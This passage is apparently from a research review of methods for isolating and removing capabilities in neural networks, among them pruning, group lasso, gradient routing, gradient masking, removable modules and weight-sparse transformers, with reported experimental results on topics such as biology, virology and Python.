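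The pruning experiment used networks trained on two families of tasks, each with three simple tasks and a composite task built from them. The goal was to keep one composite task (A) and lose the other (B). Neurons were deleted in order of how little their removal changed the loss on A, and the pruned network was then trained for another 1,000 steps. A network can't learn a composite task from scratch in 1,000 steps, so if a task came back, part of its mechanism must have survived the pruning.

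Even after as much pruning as A allowed, some of B was often recoverable. Some neurons mattered for most of the tasks, including tasks from different families. But across five random seeds and five widths, B was lost for good in some networks and recoverable in others. Two networks with the same design and the same tasks can therefore differ in how separable their skills are. This is a problem for studies of large language models, which usually examine only one training run of each model.

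### Gathering a skill into fewer neurons

Michaud and colleagues then trained the networks further on task A alone, with a penalty called group lasso. Training minimised

loss on A + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ wᵢ²)

Each group g contains one neuron's incoming and outgoing weights and its bias (a constant added to its input). The square root is the group's length as a vector, so the penalty is λ times the sum of these lengths over all neurons.

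A small example shows why this penalty gathers a skill into few neurons. Suppose the network has to pass on a positive number unchanged. One neuron can do this with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, which gives it a length of √2, or about 1.41. Two neurons can do it together if all four weights are about 0.71, because each then passes on half the number. Each neuron now has a length of 1, so the total is 2 and the penalty is higher. The more common penalty on the sum of squared weights is 2 in both cases, so it doesn't push training toward either arrangement.

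Group lasso also pulls a neuron's weights towards zero equally hard whether they are large or small, while the pull of a squared penalty weakens as the weights shrink. With group lasso, the weights of neurons that do nothing for task A therefore keep shrinking towards zero.

After 10,000 steps of this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing A. They could not recover B at any level of pruning, even a light one, so the penalised training had probably erased B before they deleted anything. The method is therefore better suited to keeping one skill than to removing one, because a developer who wanted to remove a single capability would have to include examples of everything else in the training data.

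### Is there a Python region?

Michaud and colleagues also pruned the language model Llama-3.2-1B while trying to keep its ability to predict Python code. They estimated each neuron's importance by summing a gradient score like SNIP over its weights. They scored entries of the residual stream the same way, treating the deletion of an entry as the deletion of every weight that reads from it or writes to it. A group lasso penalty made the model easier to prune but slightly worse at Python. Pruning without the penalty and then retraining on Python seemed more efficient overall.

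They then compared deleting the lowest-scoring parts with deleting random ones. The model pruned by score did better at first, but retraining closed the gap. In one comparison, they deleted half the neurons and a fifth of the residual stream's entries. When the model pruned by score had returned to its original loss of about 1.3, the randomly pruned model had a loss of 1.301.

Random deletion left the model at no lasting disadvantage. If Python ability depended on a fixed set of neurons, deleting about half of them should have caused one. Either the ability is spread so widely that any half of the neurons is a good starting point, or retraining can rebuild what is missing. In both cases, other neurons could take over the function of a "Python region" found by deletion.

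However, the experiment doesn't rule out such a region. The scores used only Python, with no retain data, so a high-scoring neuron may matter for all text, not just Python. The scores were also much less reliable for entries of the residual stream than for neurons. The correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and measured effects was 0.80 for neurons but 0.05 for entries, so "targeted" pruning of the entries may have been close to random.

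Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method is simple and that a more sophisticated one might separate skills better. They tested the pruned language models only on Python, so we don't know which other abilities the models lost.

### Deciding in advance which weights learn what

In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced, restricts this. In its simplest form, a training step changes a weight by

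change = −η · m · g

where g is the gradient and η is the step size. The mask m is 1 if this kind of example is allowed to change the weight and 0 if it isn't. The whole network still helps to compute the output. If texts about viruses can change only certain neurons, deleting those neurons later should remove most of what the network learned from the texts.

An alternative to gradient routing is data filtering, which leaves the target data out of training. Cloud and colleagues compared the two methods in a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests or trees. For gradient routing, they added neurons for these forest stories, deleted those neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on the other stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering removed the topic most robustly. When some labels were missing, gradient routing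 did better, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. But gradient routing made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to the amount of data it routed.

Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled examples builds useful features in the chosen neurons. Those neurons also activate on unlabelled forest stories and already predict part of the text, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. In another model, they routed only the token "California" to one entry of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

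Their largest test separated capabilities less cleanly. In a model with 700 million parameters, they routed 20 tokens such as "virus" and "RNA" to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts related to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text and tried to restore the biological knowledge with two examples. The increase was larger on the biological texts only after these steps, when it was 0.18, compared with 0.03 on web text.

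### Less leakage and slower relearning

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) masked the gradients of the weights, whereas Cloud and colleagues had masked the gradients of activations. Masking activation gradients also disturbs learning in earlier layers and lets target data change some weights outside the chosen region. The newer method also switches that region off while the model trains on labelled retain data, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

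To measure leakage, they trained a model with 64 million parameters on stories in English and Spanish and then deleted the Spanish region. A fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. The remaining network was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Filtering would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

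In a larger, 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. They then deleted these and retrained the model on a half-biology mixture until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything.

| How the model lost biology | Steps needed to relearn it | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
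| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The masked model was worse at general text than the filtered ones, which may explain part of its slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with an equally weak model trained without the biology articles, the two ended up relearning at about the same rate. Even so, the masked model took far longer to relearn biology than a model treated with RMU. Masking wasted the equivalent of 5% to 6% of the training compute.

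Missing labels may be less of a problem for filtering than these experiments suggest. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that filtering can also work with noisy labels if pretraining uses enough compute.

### Removable modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of gradient routing so far. Each feed-forward block has one large core module and a small extra module for each restricted subject, which the researchers switch off to remove that subject. Core text always trains the core. Text about a restricted subject always trains that subject's module, and also trains the core with a probability that the researchers choose. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject but makes the subject harder to remove.

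Roland and colleagues measure the result by a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology texts as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. The ratio doesn't measure how much of the capability remains, because a model learns most of the general language in such texts early in training. In a small model trained on stories, the ratio was 0.61 on one removed topic, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without that topic. The ratio averaged 0.95 on the topics they kept.

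In a model with 800 million parameters, the restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With full labels, switching off modules worked about as well as filtering. With half the labels missing, the average ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for modules and 0.85 for filtering. Modules produced five versions of the model from one training run, while filtering would need five runs. The modules added at most 10% to the active feed-forward parameters.

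The method continued to match filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and removal became more effective as the models grew. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, since there was only one run at each size from 2 billion parameters up, and the 5-billion-parameter model did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept. The researchers also don't know whether the separation would survive chat and safety training. In a blog post with the same title, they call the work preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied the method to its production models.

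A separate module for every source would be impractical if the sources were individual documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, also argue that isolating sources completely stops a model from learning what they have in common. They built on *Memorization Sinks* (2025), which collected memorised text in designated neurons, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. In each layer, 500 feed-forward neurons were active for every article, and each article also used its own random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000.

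A fact found in only one article tends to be stored in that article's neurons, because training on other articles rarely changes them. Shared facts build up in the 500 common neurons. When Ghosal and colleagues replaced an article's neurons with those of the most similar article, the model lost facts unique to the original article and kept shared ones, much like a model retrained without that article. The model also did as well as a standard transformer on general language tests.

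This method is easier to use for switching an article off than for deleting it. Two articles share 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 pool neurons per layer on average, so permanently deleting one article's neurons would remove at least one neuron from most other articles. The main Wikipedia test left all the neurons in place, so anyone with the weights and the right selection could switch the article back on.

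Labels may not always be necessary. *Learn to be Unlearned* (2026) groups training texts by meaning automatically and steers each group's updates mainly to one block of weights. Applying existing unlearning methods only to a group's block did less damage to other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports the reasoning behind this approach. It controlled entanglement during training and found that unlearning does more damage when entanglement is higher.

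### Networks made mostly of zeros

Gradient routing requires someone to choose which capabilities to separate before training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead made separation more likely for any capability by leaving each neuron very few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code, and after every step set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

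A learned mask picked out the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple coding tasks with the rest of the network fixed at its average activations. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss on code. Deleting a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

One circuit uses only nine connections to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the text.

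Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, mostly reproduced the smaller circuits but showed that the mask can find mechanisms that the model doesn't use. He used the mask to look for a circuit that does a nonsensical task, following a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when". This produced a circuit with about 30 units and over 95% accuracy, although a sensible pronoun task needed only about 10 units. In another test, many circuits failed on sentences with two names of the same gender, where the full model was right 81% of the time.

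Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed, which leaves open whether sparse training is a good idea. He also set deleted units to zero instead of their average value, and thinks this may have made his circuits less faithful. Gao and colleagues have stronger evidence for one of their circuits, which tracks nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text. They correctly predicted from this averaging that long lists would confuse the full model.

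Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. In their survey, Barez and colleagues write that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights is still a challenge. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the non-zero weights in sparse models have a function that can be described individually, which is far less common in ordinary models.

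Making an existing model sparser takes less compute than training a sparse one from scratch. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to use only about 0.4% of their attention connections, with no increase in loss. This simplifies how information moves between tokens, but it doesn't make the feed-forward weights sparse.

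### Imposing a separation or looking for one

Gradient routing requires a developer to name the capability before training and label a good share of the examples. Pruning a finished model requires neither, so a researcher can choose a new capability at any time. But pruning works only if training has already put the capability in parts that a researcher can find with a score. Alignment training seems to do this for harmful answers in some models, though nobody designed it to.

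The two methods also require computation at different stages. Pruning is applied to a trained model, and Wei and colleagues' experiments took minutes on one graphics card, while gradient routing requires training a model from the start. An extra 5% or 6% may be acceptable to a developer who is about to train one anyway.

Routing gives developers better assurance that a capability has been removed, because they know which weights the labelled data could change and can compare the result with a model that never saw the data. Harmful abilities largely returned after Orgad and colleagues briefly retrained their pruned models, whereas routed models have resisted relearning about as well as models trained on filtered data. These test results don't guarantee removal, however. Neither routing nor filtering will remove a capability that the permitted data also teach. Roland and colleagues accept that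 no method may be able to cleanly separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

Separating capabilities through training reveals little about how ordinary models are organised. When Boglioni and colleagues planted personal details in randomly chosen weights, the models' scores on general tests barely changed, so a network can store information in places with no natural connection to it. Researchers could plant a broad capability such as coding in known weights, then try to locate it using the scores from pruning studies. This would show how far to trust the regions those studies report.
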